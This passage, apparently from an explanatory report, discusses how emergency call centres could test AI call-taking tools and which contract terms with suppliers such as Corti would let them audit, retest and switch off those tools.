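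A call centre could still adopt much of this. It could sort its AI functions by what happens when they fail, and require little evidence for a tool that summarises finished calls, more for an alert that only adds help, and most for anything that diverts a caller. It could also write down an operational design domain. Suppose this lists four language groups and three kinds of telephone line, and the centre wants 100 cardiac arrests in the test for each of the 12 combinations. The test would need 1,200 arrests, which would take more than 17 months of calls in Copenhagen even if the arrests were spread evenly across the combinations, and they wouldn't be. The centre could then restrict the system to the combinations it has tested, or state openly which ones it hasn't.

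Aircraft makers have two advantages over call centres. They can use physical models to simulate a runway in fog, while nobody can reliably simulate a frightened caller. They also need approval from an authority that doesn't profit from the sale.

### Supplier access and contract terms

A centre needs evidence to write a safety case, and its best chance of securing access to that evidence is before it signs the contract. Access is harder to get later, as in Seattle, where fire officials couldn't explain to Beekman what was in their current contracts with Corti. The committee's chair wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by nurses, as some other cities do, but AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025. Scoggins told Beekman that AMR would have to agree to any change made before the contract expires, and that the department hadn't yet asked.

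A contract for a system that affects live calls should include at least these terms:

| Term | What it allows the centre to do |
|---|---|
| Logs of every score and prompt, including calls with no prompt | Count misses and replay failed calls |
| Outcome data from any contractor who takes over the caller | Find out whether diversions were safe |
| Permission to run independent tests and publish the results | Let outsiders check the supplier's claims |
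| Advance notice of each new version, with the old one kept available | Retest before the change reaches callers |
| Accuracy requirements for named groups of callers | Reject a system that fails some of them |
| The right to switch off one function and keep the rest | Suspend the prompts without losing the call-taking software |

The last term would be useful in a city like Seattle, where the department rebuilt its call-taking process around custom software from Corti. If the prompts can't be turned off separately, suspending them would mean replacing the dispatchers' main tool.

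Suppliers may resist some of these terms, particularly publication, because a bad result in one city could lose them sales elsewhere. A small centre has little power to insist, but several centres could buy together and share one evaluation, provided each repeats the tests that depend on its own callers. The centre should also set an expiry date for its approval and, if the agreed outcome data haven't arrived by then, switch the system off until they do.
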